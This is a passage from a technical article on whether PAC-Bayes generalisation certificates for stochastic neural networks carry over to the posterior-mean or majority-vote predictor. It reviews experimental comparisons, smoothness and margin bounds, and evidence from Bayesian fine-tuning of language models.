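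These figures compare the random network with the original trained network, which was the starting point for the posterior mean and lies close to it. Dziugaite and Roy report no error rate for the mean network, which could be better or worse than the original, so the gap between the random network and the mean network could be somewhat larger or smaller than 1.6 to 2.0 points.

In all six architectures, the gap in error rate was wider on the training images than on the test images. For T-600, it was 2.7 points on the training images and 1.6 on the test images. This is probably partly because noise can also correct mistakes, since with two classes, changing a wrong label always gives the right one. The trained network made almost no mistakes on the training images, so nearly every change made a correct label wrong. On the test images it was wrong 1.8% of the time, and the noise could correct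 some of those errors.

Two predictors can have similar error rates and still disagree often. When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, the ordinary network had a test error of 50.8% and the random network 50.3%. Both performed at chance level, so their error rates would have been close however often they disagreed. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) states that, in general, a fixed network's risk exceeds the Gibbs risk by at most the disagreement rate, which is the probability that the two predictors give different labels to a new input. The difference in risk can be far smaller than the disagreement rate if the disagreements that add errors are offset by those that correct them.

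### Three predictors from one posterior

The fullest measurements come from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who tested all three predictors for each posterior they trained. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), which each have 10,000 test images. The fully connected MNIST network had two hidden layers of 600 units, and the largest CIFAR-10 network had 15 layers and about 13 million weights.

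They centred the prior on either the random initial weights (an untrained prior) or weights first trained on part of the data (a trained prior). With a trained prior, they computed the certificate from the remaining examples. They chose each posterior's settings by its certificate, not by its test error. The table gives their results, as percentages, for one training objective, which they call $f_{\text{quad}}$.

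| Network and prior | Random | Mean | Vote | Trained separately | Certificate for random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, untrained prior | 9.21 | 5.58 | 5.72 | 1.52 | 31.55 |
| MNIST, convolutional, untrained prior | 5.13 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 0.92 | 21.65 |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained prior | 2.02 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained prior | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.55 |
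| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior from 50% of data | 24.52 | 24.39 | 24.13 | 19.46 | 30.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, prior from 50% of data | 18.09 | 17.88 | 17.83 | 15.66 | 22.56 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 50% of data | 16.68 | 16.62 | 16.53 | 14.13 | 21.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% of data | 14.63 | 14.69 | 14.49 | 14.13 | 18.06 |

Many of these differences are too small to mean anything. An error rate $p$ measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of

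$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10{,}000}},$$

which is 0.1 points when $p$ is 1% and 0.36 points when $p$ is 15%. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of the difference in the first row would be 0.37 points, so the gap of 3.63 points is about ten standard errors wide. In the fourth row, the random and mean networks differ by a single image. The gap of 0.16 points for the fully connected network with a trained prior is less than one standard error.

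On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained 24 posteriors, using three architectures, two priors and four objectives. The mean network had a lower test error than the random network in 16 cases, a higher one in 7 and the same in 1. Across all 24, the mean network's error was 0.17 points lower on average. For the eight posteriors with 15 layers, the random network's error was 0.02 points lower on average.

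The largest difference in favour of the random network was 16.18% against 16.39%, or 21 images. That is well within the noise by the calculation above, but the calculation is too cautious here because both predictors saw the same images and probably failed on many of the same ones. A sharper test counts only the images that exactly one predictor gets right. If there are $k$ of them, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{k}$ images, so a difference of 21 would reach two standard errors only if $k$ were 110 or less. The published tables do not include $k$. Each row is also a single selected training run, and the standard error does not cover variation between runs.

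On CIFAR-10, the vote had a lower error than the mean for 22 of the 24 posteriors, though by less than half a point in all but two of them. On MNIST, the vote and the mean were never more than 0.2 points apart. The theorem in the previous section allows the vote to have up to twice the error of the random network, but the vote's error was at most 0.04 points higher, and in one case it was 2 points lower.

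The mean network's test error was also below the random network's certificate for all of these posteriors, and for all 16 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained on MNIST with Gaussian weights. The smallest gap was for the convolutional network with a trained prior, where the mean network's test error was 1.05% and the certificate was 1.55%. On CIFAR-10, the gap was always at least 1.8 percentage points. So if someone had wrongly read these certificates as limits on the mean network's error, none of these test results would have contradicted them. No theorem guaranteed this, but the certificates had some slack and the mean networks were never much worse than the random ones.

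A certificate can be less useful for choosing between mean networks than between random ones. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that posteriors with lower certificates clearly tended to have lower random-network errors, but the trend was weaker for the mean network.

### What makes the gap large

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observed that the random network does markedly worse than the other two predictors on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The type of prior explains most of this contrast, though they suggest that training on CIFAR-10 may find a large region of similarly good weights, where noise does little damage. All their CIFAR-10 posteriors used trained priors. On MNIST, the mean network's advantage was 0.7 to 5.6 points with untrained priors but never more than 0.41 points with trained ones. They found the same difference between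 untrained and trained priors when they repeated the experiment on the convolutional MNIST network with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians.

Moving the mean of a weight by 0.1 adds 50 to the KL divergence if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Training has to move many weights far from an untrained prior, so a wide prior gives the better certificate. But, as the T-600 example showed, a posterior much narrower than the prior also adds a lot to the KL divergence. The lowest bound therefore comes from keeping a lot of noise in the weights wherever it doesn't raise the training error too much.

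With a trained prior, the posterior mean hardly needs to move from the prior mean, so the prior can be narrow without making the KL divergence large. For the convolutional MNIST network in the table, the divergence was only a few units in total, compared with about 8,300 for the fully connected network with an untrained prior. The posterior was almost identical to the prior, whose mean already had a test error of 1.04%, so most of the learning took place before the PAC-Bayes part of the procedure began. The near-zero gap in that row was therefore measured on an ordinarily trained network with a little noise added.

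The training objective matters for a similar reason. Each objective adds a penalty for KL divergence to the random network's training loss, and a heavier penalty leads to a noisier posterior. Write $\hat L$ for the training log loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $k$ for the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which here is almost exactly $\mathrm{KL}/n$. Two of the four objectives are

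$$f_{\text{classic}} = \hat L + \sqrt{k/2}, \qquad f_{\text{bbb}} = \hat L + 0.1\,k.$$

The second comes from Bayes by Backprop, an earlier Bayesian training method. The slope of $\sqrt{k/2}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{2k})$. At $k = 0.081$, where training with $f_{\text{classic}}$ ended, the slope is 1.24, so lowering $k$ by 0.01 is worth an extra 0.0124 of training loss. Under $f_{\text{bbb}}$, the same reduction is worth only 0.001. One can work out this price of KL for the other two objectives as well, at the values where their training ended. For the fully connected MNIST network with an untrained prior, the results line up with the price:

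| Objective | Price of KL | KL/n | Random (%) | Mean (%) | Gap (points) | Certificate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_{\text{classic}}$ | 1.24 | 0.081 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 33.0 |
| $f_{\text{quad}}$ | 1.09 | 0.138 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 31.6 |
| $f_{\text{lambda}}$ | 1.06 | 0.186 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| $f_{\text{bbb}}$ | 0.10 | 0.686 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 55.2 |

Objectives that penalize KL divergence less give random and mean networks with lower error and a smaller gap between them, but the objective with the smallest penalty has by far the worst certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they kept the objective fixed and multiplied the KL term by a small constant. For the convolutional network with an untrained prior, the gap under $f_{\text{quad}}$ fell from 2.6 to 1.1 points, while the certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%. So with an untrained prior,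 the posteriors with good certificates also have the largest gaps between the random and mean networks' error rates.

Training for a certificate penalises KL divergence much more heavily than ordinary *variational* training, which approximates the Bayesian posterior with a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Variational training adds $\mathrm{KL}/n$ to the log loss on its natural scale. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues capped the log loss and divided it by $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ to bring it into the range from 0 to 1. On the natural scale, their three objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds therefore weight KL divergence 12 to 14 times as heavily as variational training does.

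*Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (Huang, Touati and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of training stochastic versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Test errors were 0.6% to 0.9% with ordinary variational training and 1.9% to 2.9% with training for a PAC-Bayes bound. The paper attributes the difference to the bound's heavier weight on KL divergence and to the scaling of the log loss.

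The shape of the noise also matters. For a network with one hidden layer, replacing independent Gaussian noise with a more flexible distribution that lets the weights vary together cut the random network's error from 7.8% to 5.8%. The certified error bound also fell, from 24.1% to 20.4%. Independent noise does worse because it cannot be concentrated in directions where several weights can change together without affecting the output.

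For a given amount of noise, the gap also depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Lemire Paquin and colleagues express this sensitivity using the first and second derivatives of the network's scores. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that training reduced the noise most in the input and output layers, which suggests that these layers were the most sensitive.

### Larger networks and language models

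Research on Bayesian training now uses much larger networks, but most of it aims for better uncertainty estimates instead of a certificate. It compares a fixed network with a Bayesian predictor, which resembles the vote because it averages the probabilities from many draws.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) defines two common measures. The negative log likelihood is the average log loss on test examples. The *expected calibration error* is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident on a group of questions and right on 80% of them has a calibration error of 10 percentage points for that group.

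The error rates are a safer basis for comparing the three predictors than the log losses, because some of the log losses in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' tables are too low for the error rates reported with them. Each mislabelled image has a log loss of at least $\ln 2$, as in the previous section, so an error rate of 1.05% implies an average log loss of at least 0.0073, or 0.0006 after scaling. Their table gives 0.0003 for the mean network with that error rate. The figures for the vote have the same problem.

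For language models, most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning. A popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pre-trained weights alone and trains small extra matrices. Bayesian versions put a posterior on some or all of the new weights. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) compares a Bayesian predictor of this kind with the fixed network at the most probable weights, which for a Gaussian posterior is the mean network. Their accuracies are almost the same, but their log losses are not:

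| Training examples | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Accuracy, Bayesian (%) | Log loss, fixed | Log loss, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 0.597 | 0.326 |
| 256 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.512 | 0.291 |
| 1,024 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.479 | 0.231 |
| 4,096 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 0.332 | 0.203 |

The fixed network makes about as many mistakes but is far too confident in them. With 64 examples, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 91.5%, but its log loss also rose, from 0.384 to 0.597. Averaging over the posterior mostly corrects this overconfidence if the prior is suitable. When the experimenters chose the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, a standard alternative, the Bayesian predictor's log loss with 64 examples was 0.621, no better than the fixed network's. With 4,096 examples, the same method gave a log loss of 0.160, the best result of all.

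*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on a small set of commonsense questions. Adding a second layer of uncertainty estimation after training left accuracy unchanged at 71.62%, while the calibration error fell from 8.3 to 7.3 points and the log loss fell from 0.66 to 0.60.

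These results agree with the small-image finding that the mean network and the vote have nearly the same error rate. They also show that equal error rates do not make the predictors interchangeable for someone who relies on the stated probabilities. The usual certificate limits only the rate of wrong labels, so even if it carried over to the mean network, a user could not use it to judge how far to trust that network's confidence.

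There is much less evidence on the random network itself. An averaged prediction can be accurate even when single draws are not, because errors that differ between draws partly cancel out. For log loss, the average loss of single draws is never lower than the loss of the averaged prediction, by the Gibbs–Bayes inequality in the previous section. The good log losses of Bayesian fine-tuning therefore do not guarantee similar losses for a network that draws new weights for every question.

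A stochastic model can match or beat its deterministic counterpart on average while its individual draws often disagree, as one language-model experiment illustrates. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) puts the noise on a transformer's internal units instead of its weights and compares the result with a deterministic transformer trained separately under matched conditions. The variational model had a lower log loss (5.47 against 5.67) and a lower calibration error (4.4 points against 6.0). But its "top-1 flip rate", a measure of how often the most probable next token changes from draw to draw, was 33%. Both models were weak, ranking the right token first less than 18% of the time, and near-ties between tokens are common in such models, so a stronger model would probably change its answer less often.

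Comparisons with separately trained networks give mixed results. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and large image classifiers from scratch with a variational method that consistently matched or beat the standard optimiser, Adam, using nearly the same amount of computation. But *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that Bayes by Backprop fell to near-chance accuracy when fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a small two-choice task, although the paper's own Bayesian method did better there than ordinary fine-tuning. Noise on the weights therefore need not reduce a large network's accuracy, but it can do so severely if the method handles it badly.

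None of these language-model posteriors was trained by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. Since the gap on MNIST depended heavily on how strongly training penalised KL divergence, a small gap after ordinary Bayesian fine-tuning is weak evidence about a posterior trained for a tight certificate. The prior gives more reason to expect a small gap, because fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, which is in effect a trained prior, and with trained priors the random and mean networks had similar error rates on both image datasets.

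*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) uses this kind of head start to get informative certificates from as few as 100 examples, by merging existing fine-tuned models. Its Gaussian certificates apply to the random predictor. A second version restricts the choice to a finite list of merged models and certifies a fixed one, which removes the gap between random and deterministic error rates.

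## What must be added to prove a bound for the mean network?

A proof needs some property that the alarm monitor and the Gaussian counterexample lack. Researchers have tried smoothness of the loss and the network, a guarantee that the random network repeats the fixed network's mistakes, and a classification margin wider than the effect of the noise. These conditions have given informative bounds for majority votes and some networks with one hidden layer, but not yet for deep ReLU networks, whose hidden units output $\max(0, z)$.

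### The exact price of moving to the mean

Lemire Paquin and colleagues begin with an identity that holds for any loss. Let $\mu$ be the posterior mean, and let $R$ and $\hat R$ be the average loss on new data and on the training data. The *Jensen gap* is the mean network's loss minus the random network's, so it is negative when the mean network does better. The mean network's risk is the Gibbs risk plus the Jensen gap on new data:

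$$R(\mu) = R(Q) + \big[R(\mu) - R(Q)\big].$$

A PAC-Bayes bound limits $R(Q)$ to at most $\hat R(Q) + C$, where $C$ is the term that contains the KL divergence. The random network's training loss, in turn, is the mean network's training loss minus the Jensen gap on the training data:

$$\hat R(Q) = \hat R(\mu) - \big[\hat R(\mu) - \hat R(Q)\big].$$

Putting the three together gives

$$R(\mu) \le \hat R(\mu) + C + \Omega, \qquad \Omega = \big[R(\mu) - R(Q)\big] - \big[\hat R(\mu) - \hat R(Q)\big].$$

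The extra term $\Omega$ is the generalisation gap of the Jensen gap, that is, the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the training data. The only inequality in the derivation is the PAC-Bayes bound, so $\Omega$ is exactly what must be added to the random network's bound to get a bound for its mean.

Such a bound can hold despite the counterexamples. In the Gaussian one, the mean network is wrong on every input, including the training data, while the random network is almost never wrong. The Jensen gap is therefore close to 1 on both training and new data, and $\Omega$ is close to zero. The bound is then at least 1 because $\hat R(\mu)$ is 1. More generally, a mean network that is bad everywhere can be detected by its high training error. The dangerous case is a mean network whose advantage over the random network is larger on the training data than on new data, as can happen when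 it has memorised some of the training examples.

The T-600 experiment gives a rough estimate of $\Omega$. If the original trained network is a fair stand-in for the mean network, the error rates in the previous section imply a Jensen gap of $-2.7$ percentage points on the training data and about $-1.6$ on new data, so $\Omega$ was about 1.1 points. That is small compared with the certificate of 16.1%, but the estimate uses test images, and a guarantee from training data alone has to bound $\Omega$ without them.

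### How smoothness limits the price

To bound $\Omega$, Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume that the loss is a smooth function of the network's scores. If the scores move by a distance $d$, the loss changes by at most $\ell d$ and its slope by at most $\beta d$. Write $f_w(x)$ for the vector of scores that weights $w$ give to input $x$. The Jensen gap on one example is then, in absolute value, at most

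$$\ell\,\big\|f_\mu(x) - \mathbb{E}[f_w(x)]\big\| + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[f_w(x)].$$

The first part is the distance between the mean network's scores and the random network's average scores. It is zero for a linear model, but it accounts for the whole gap in the alarm monitor, where the mean network outputs 0 and every draw outputs $|x|$. The second part reflects the curvature of the loss over the range of scores that the noise produces. For networks with smooth hidden units and the same noise level $\sigma$ on every weight, Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that the two parts together are at most $b\sigma^2$, where $b$ depends on the sizes of the layers and their weights. This is an upper bound, unlike the Taylor estimate with the Hessian trace, which drops terms.

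It follows that $\Omega$ is at most $2b\sigma^2$, but this bound does not shrink as the amount of training data $n$ grows. Getting one that does requires showing that the average Jensen gap on the training data is close to its average on new data. This would be routine for a mean chosen in advance, but the mean depends on the training data, so the result has to hold simultaneously for every mean within some distance $r$ of the origin.

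The tool for this is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. If they match random signs poorly, none of them can look very different on training data and new data. The Jensen gap matches them poorly if it changes slowly as the mean moves, which happens when the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights are small. The result is

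$$\Omega \le \frac{2\sqrt{\pi}\,r\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\beta^2 J + \ell^2 H} + 8b\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ summarises the first derivatives and $H$ the second. Both are averages over the training inputs and the noise, but they take the worst case over the permitted means. Everything on the right vanishes as $n$ grows. (Some researchers doubt that bounds covering a whole class of networks at once can work for deep learning, as Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020) note in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*.)

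Less noise makes $\Omega$ smaller but the KL divergence larger. As an invented example, take a two-class linear model with 55,000 training examples, inputs of length at most 1, a weight vector of length 5 with $r = 5$, a loss between 0 and 1 with $\beta = 1$, and $\delta = 0.05$. The prior is centred on zero with the same noise level as the posterior, so the KL divergence is $25/(2\sigma^2)$. The linear version of the theorem then adds these amounts to the mean model's training loss:

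| Noise ($\sigma$) | Limit on $\Omega$ | PAC-Bayes term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.113 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.107 | 0.112 |

The best noise level lies in between. One can search a grid of levels for it at a small extra cost.

### Linear models and networks with one hidden layer

For linear classifiers, the smoothness approach gives competitive bounds. With 100,000 examples, the bound from Lemire Paquin and colleagues was tighter than a standard Rademacher bound for the same models at moderate weight sizes and about equal at large ones. On MNIST, a version that uses the binary KL divergence was tighter at every weight size they tried. An earlier guarantee for linear classifiers with Gaussian weights bounds the mean classifier's risk by twice the Gibbs risk, but that factor of two does not shrink with more data.

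The results for neural networks are much weaker. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, using the error function (erf), an S-shaped curve, as the activation. They compared their bound with one from *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021). That bound uses the margin, which is the right label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

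At the true sample size, both bounds equalled 1 after optimisation, so they gave no information. To compare them, Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated the formulas as if there had been 6 billion training images in one experiment and 100 billion in another, although MNIST has only 60,000. They also replaced the worst-case values of $J$ and $H$ with the largest values seen during training, which makes their bound look better than a valid one would. They state that these figures are not guarantees.

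The comparison does show that both bounds grew as the networks got wider, even though the test error fell slightly. The smoothness bound grew more slowly. At the lower of two learning rates, doubling the width of the hidden layer multiplied the smoothness bound by about 1.21 and the margin bound by about 1.69. At the higher rate, the factors were 1.30 and 1.37.

The theorem requires scores that are twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks because of the kink in $\max(0, z)$. It also excludes the zero-one loss, so bounding an error rate requires a smooth loss that is never below the zero-one loss, which makes the bound somewhat looser. The theorem also assumes equal noise on all weights, whereas most neural network certificates learn a separate noise level for each weight.

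The quantities in the bound may still be useful for training. Lemire Paquin and colleagues added a rough estimate of $J$ and $H$ to the training loss of an eight-layer network with smooth hidden units. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images, test accuracy rose from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%. This suggests that sensitivity to the weights is related to performance on new data, but it does not certify anything about the network.

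### Do the two predictors share their mistakes?

Leblanc and Germain work with error rates directly and need no smoothness. Their identity splits the Gibbs risk between the inputs that a fixed predictor $h$ gets wrong, where the random network's error rate is $A$, and those that $h$ gets right, where it is $B$:

$$R(Q) = A\,R(h) + B\,(1 - R(h)).$$

Collecting the terms in $R(h)$ gives $R(Q) - B = (A - B)\,R(h)$, and if $A$ and $B$ differ,

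$$R(h) = \frac{R(Q) - B}{A - B}.$$

Suppose a fixed network mislabels 3% of inputs, and the random network mislabels 80% of those and 2% of the rest. The random network's error rate is $0.8 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 0.97 = 0.0434$, and the formula gives the fixed network's error rate as $(0.0434 - 0.02)/(0.8 - 0.02) = 0.03$.

In practice, we would have a certificate for $R(Q)$, say 0.06, and would need lower bounds on $A$ and $B$. If we know only that $A$ is at least 0.5, as for the vote predictor, the fixed network's risk is at most 0.12. If $A$ is at least 0.8, this upper bound falls to 0.075. If $B$ is also at least 0.02, it falls to 0.051, which is below the certificate for $R(Q)$. A larger $B$ lowers the bound because the random network's errors where the fixed one is right count toward the Gibbs risk, so shared mistakes can account for less of it.

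Such limits are hard to establish. For a predictor $h$ chosen before seeing the data, one can apply a PAC-Bayes bound separately to the training examples that $h$ gets right and to those it gets wrong. Each bound divides the KL divergence by the number of examples in its group, and a well-trained network gets few training examples wrong. Suppose a mean network made 100 mistakes on the T-600 training images, and the random network got 90% of those images wrong. With a KL divergence of 5144, the right-hand side of the bound would be about 51, and the lower limit on $A$ would be about $10^{-25}$. If the mean network made no mistakes on the training data, the second group would be empty and its bound could not be computed.

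These bounds are also not valid for a network chosen using the same data. Training tries to remove the network's mistakes on that data, so the examples it still gets wrong are not a random sample of the inputs it will get wrong in future. Leblanc and Germain avoid this by looking for lower limits on $A$ and $B$ that hold with certainty for every $h$ in a class, however $h$ was chosen. Useful limits of this kind exist for weighted majority votes but not for neural networks in general, since $A$ is zero in the alarm monitor.

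A vote among three voters with weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 fails only if the voters who are wrong hold at least half the weight. The smallest such total is $0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6$. So whenever the vote is wrong, a random predictor that picks one voter with probability equal to its weight is wrong with probability at least 0.6. The vote's risk is therefore at most $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times the random predictor's risk, called the Gibbs risk. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the factor is 1.25. If the weights can be split into two equal halves, the factor is the familiar two. Finding the most even split is computationally hard in general, but standard software could do it for the votes in the experiments, which included forests of 200 decision trees.

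Leblanc and Germain tested this *partition bound* on 12 datasets. It was at least as good as the best of five earlier bounds on every dataset, and about half as large on several. The table shows results for five of the datasets, in percentages. They trained a separate vote with each method, so the test errors differ too.

| Dataset | Partition bound | Test error of that vote | Best earlier bound | Test error of that vote |
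|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 23.2 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 22.2 |
| MUSH | 6.1 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| SENSOR | 1.4 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| MNIST | 23.6 | 22.6 | 26.9 | 8.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.6 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 18.3 |

After training, the method adjusts the voters' weights to make an even split impossible, for example by setting small weights to zero and increasing large ones. That reduces the factor, but it probably also puts most of the weight on a few trees and loses the benefit of voting. On SENSOR, the method improved both the bound and the vote. On MNIST, it lowered the bound by 3 points but nearly tripled the error. With a different type of posterior, the same method produced an MNIST vote with 4.3% test error and a bound of 31.3%. Anyone choosing between the two MNIST votes for deployment would surely prefer this one, despite its looser bound.

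These votes weight each voter by its average weight under the posterior, so they are mean predictors. Leblanc and Germain leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

### A network that is itself a vote

Some networks with one hidden layer are majority votes in disguise. Consider a hidden unit that outputs only $+1$ or $-1$, the sign of $u \cdot x$, where $u$ is a Gaussian vector with mean $m$ and variance 1 in each component. Its average output is

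$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(u \cdot x)] = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m \cdot x}{\sqrt2\,\|x\|}\right).$$

A deterministic erf unit therefore computes exactly the average output of a random sign unit. A layer of erf units, followed by fixed output weights, computes the average score of a random network with sign units. In this case, averaging the weights and averaging the predictions give the same deterministic network, because each erf unit already averages over the random weights.

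*Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* (Biggs and Guedj, 2022) uses such a rewriting to certify fixed networks with erf units or GELU units, another smooth type. Biggs and Guedj call this "a partial solution" in their slides. The bounds are informative on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for networks trained in the usual way, with stochastic gradient descent. They come from a different theorem than the margin bound that Lemire Paquin and colleagues found to be vacuous. However, the bounds apply only to networks with a single hidden layer and one of these two activations, and all inputs must be scaled to the same length.

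### Margins wider than the noise

For deeper networks, most attempts rely on margins. If the correct label scores at least 2 points above every other label in the mean network, and noise on the weights always moves each score by less than 1 point, then every draw from the posterior gives the same label as the mean network. A guarantee for the draws therefore also applies to the mean network.

In 2018, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro turned this into a PAC-Bayes bound. They fix a margin $\gamma$ and suppose that the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$, so the difference between any two scores changes by less than $\gamma/2$.

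1. If the mean network mislabels a new input, its margin there is zero or negative, so the noisy network's margin is below $\gamma/2$. The mean network's error rate is therefore at most the noisy network's rate of margins below $\gamma/2$.
2. A PAC-Bayes bound limits this rate on new data by the same rate on the training data plus a term for the KL divergence.
3. If a noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the mean network's margin there is below $\gamma$.

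The random network has now dropped out, except for the KL divergence. The argument does not even need all draws to behave well. If at least half of them do, one can discard the rest at a modest cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\mu) \le \hat R_\gamma(\mu) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma(\mu)$ is the share of training examples on which the mean network's margin is at most $\gamma$.

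This bound applies to the ordinary error rate and allows ReLU units. In exchange, it counts correct predictions on the training data as errors when their margin is small. More importantly, it requires small noise, whereas training for a tight certificate favours large noise.

*On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, by Biggs and Guedj, gives the general form of the argument, which requires the random predictions to concentrate around some value. Its results cover linear classifiers, erf networks and deep ReLU networks. Where the predictions do not concentrate, the paper offers a compromise that removes only part of the certified predictor's randomness.

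### Can a low-rank posterior certify its own centre?

The noise in a margin proof is usually introduced only for the proof and need not resemble the posterior that training produced. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *When Does a Low-Rank Bayesian Neural Network Certify Its Deterministic Center?*, ask when the learned posterior can be used instead. They study networks whose weight matrices are products of two thin matrices, $W = UV^\top$. If each thin matrix has 10 columns, a layer with 600 inputs and 600 outputs has 12,000 parameters instead of the usual 360,000. The posterior is a Gaussian over the entries of $U$ and $V$.

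The factorisation also causes a problem, because doubling $U$ and halving $V$ leaves the network unchanged but alters the size of the factors, and therefore the apparent complexity in the bound. In one test, such rescaling changed the complexity by more than a factor of ten. Toure and Stephens fix this by deriving balanced factors from the weight matrix itself, so that $U$ and $V$ are equally large. If the prior and posterior have the same noise levels, the complexity term then depends on the sum of each weight matrix's singular values, which favours low-rank matrices.

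Their conditions use the *spectral norm* of a matrix, written $\|W\|$, which is the most that it can stretch a vector. Let $\rho_i$ be a high-probability limit on the spectral norm of the noise in layer $i$, divided by that of the layer itself. For a network with $D$ layers and inputs of length at most $M$, they require

$$\rho_i \le \frac1D \ \text{ for every layer}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^D \rho_i < \frac{\gamma}{4eM\,\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_D\|},$$

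where $e \approx 2.718$. If both conditions hold, at least half of the posterior's draws keep every score within $\gamma/4$ of the centre network's, and the margin bound applies to the centre.

Toure and Stephens checked these conditions on a small ReLU network with one hidden layer and artificial data. The condition on single layers held easily, but the condition on the sum failed because the noise was 37 times too large. Yet 98% of their posterior samples stayed within the permitted distance on validation data, and the theorem needs only 50%. So the noise was probably harmless, although the proof could not establish that.

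Shrinking the noise to 2% of its learned level satisfied both conditions. But making the posterior fifty times narrower increases its KL divergence, by 3.4 to 3.9 per parameter if it started no wider than the prior. The average KL divergence in T-600 was 0.011 per weight. Toure and Stephens do not report the resulting error bound or claim that it would be informative for large modern networks. The theorem also requires fully connected layers without bias terms, so it does not cover convolutional networks.

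### Why the bounds stay loose for deep ReLU networks

The product of spectral norms is the main obstacle. Using it treats every layer as stretching the effect of the noise as much as it can, but in a real network the noise rarely lines up with the worst direction in each layer. The resulting overestimate grows quickly with depth. For inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and layers with a spectral norm of 2, the condition on the sum allows noise of about 1.1% of each layer's spectral norm in a two-layer network, but only about 0.0009% in a ten-layer network. When a network has many more weights than training examples, a posterior that much narrower than the prior has too large a KL divergence for an informative bound.

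Banerjee and colleagues point out that some bounds of this type even increase with the size of the training set, presumably because the weights grow when there are more examples to fit.

In their own approach, Banerjee and colleagues avoid the product of norms. For any one input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear network that contains only its active connections, and this linear network is smooth in its weights. They use this to replace the worst case with an estimate of how noise typically affects the margin. In their bound, a weight adds to the complexity if it has moved far from its starting value or if the loss curves sharply around it. They did not try to make the bound numerically tight, but it tightened with more training data and loosened with more random labels, as a good measure of generalisation should. However, it also contains a term for the chance that noise changes the margin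 too much. This term shrinks as the margin grows, but more data alone does not reduce it.

The other methods do not supply what is missing, because the smoothness theorem excludes ReLU units and nobody has found a lower limit on shared mistakes that holds for deep networks. One can still certify a fixed deep network without using a random one. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* does this by compressing the fine-tuned part of the model and certifying the compressed version, which is also the one deployed. The KL divergence then depends on how many bits it takes to describe that version, so poor compression weakens the guarantee.

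## Can fresh data certify the deployed network instead?

Fresh data can certify any fixed network, including the deep ReLU networks for which the proofs in the previous section failed. Those proofs had to rely on the training data, which had already shaped the weights. One can use new unlabelled examples to extend the random network's certificate to the deployed network, but the bound becomes looser. If the new examples are labelled, one can bound the deployed network's risk directly, usually much more tightly, without the random network.

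### Counting disagreements

Let $f$ be the deployed network and $h$ any other classifier. Whenever they give an input the same label, they are either both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ only because of inputs on which they disagree:

$$R(f) - R(h) = \Pr[f \text{ wrong}, h \text{ right}] - \Pr[f \text{ right}, h \text{ wrong}] \le \Pr[f(x) \ne h(x)].$$

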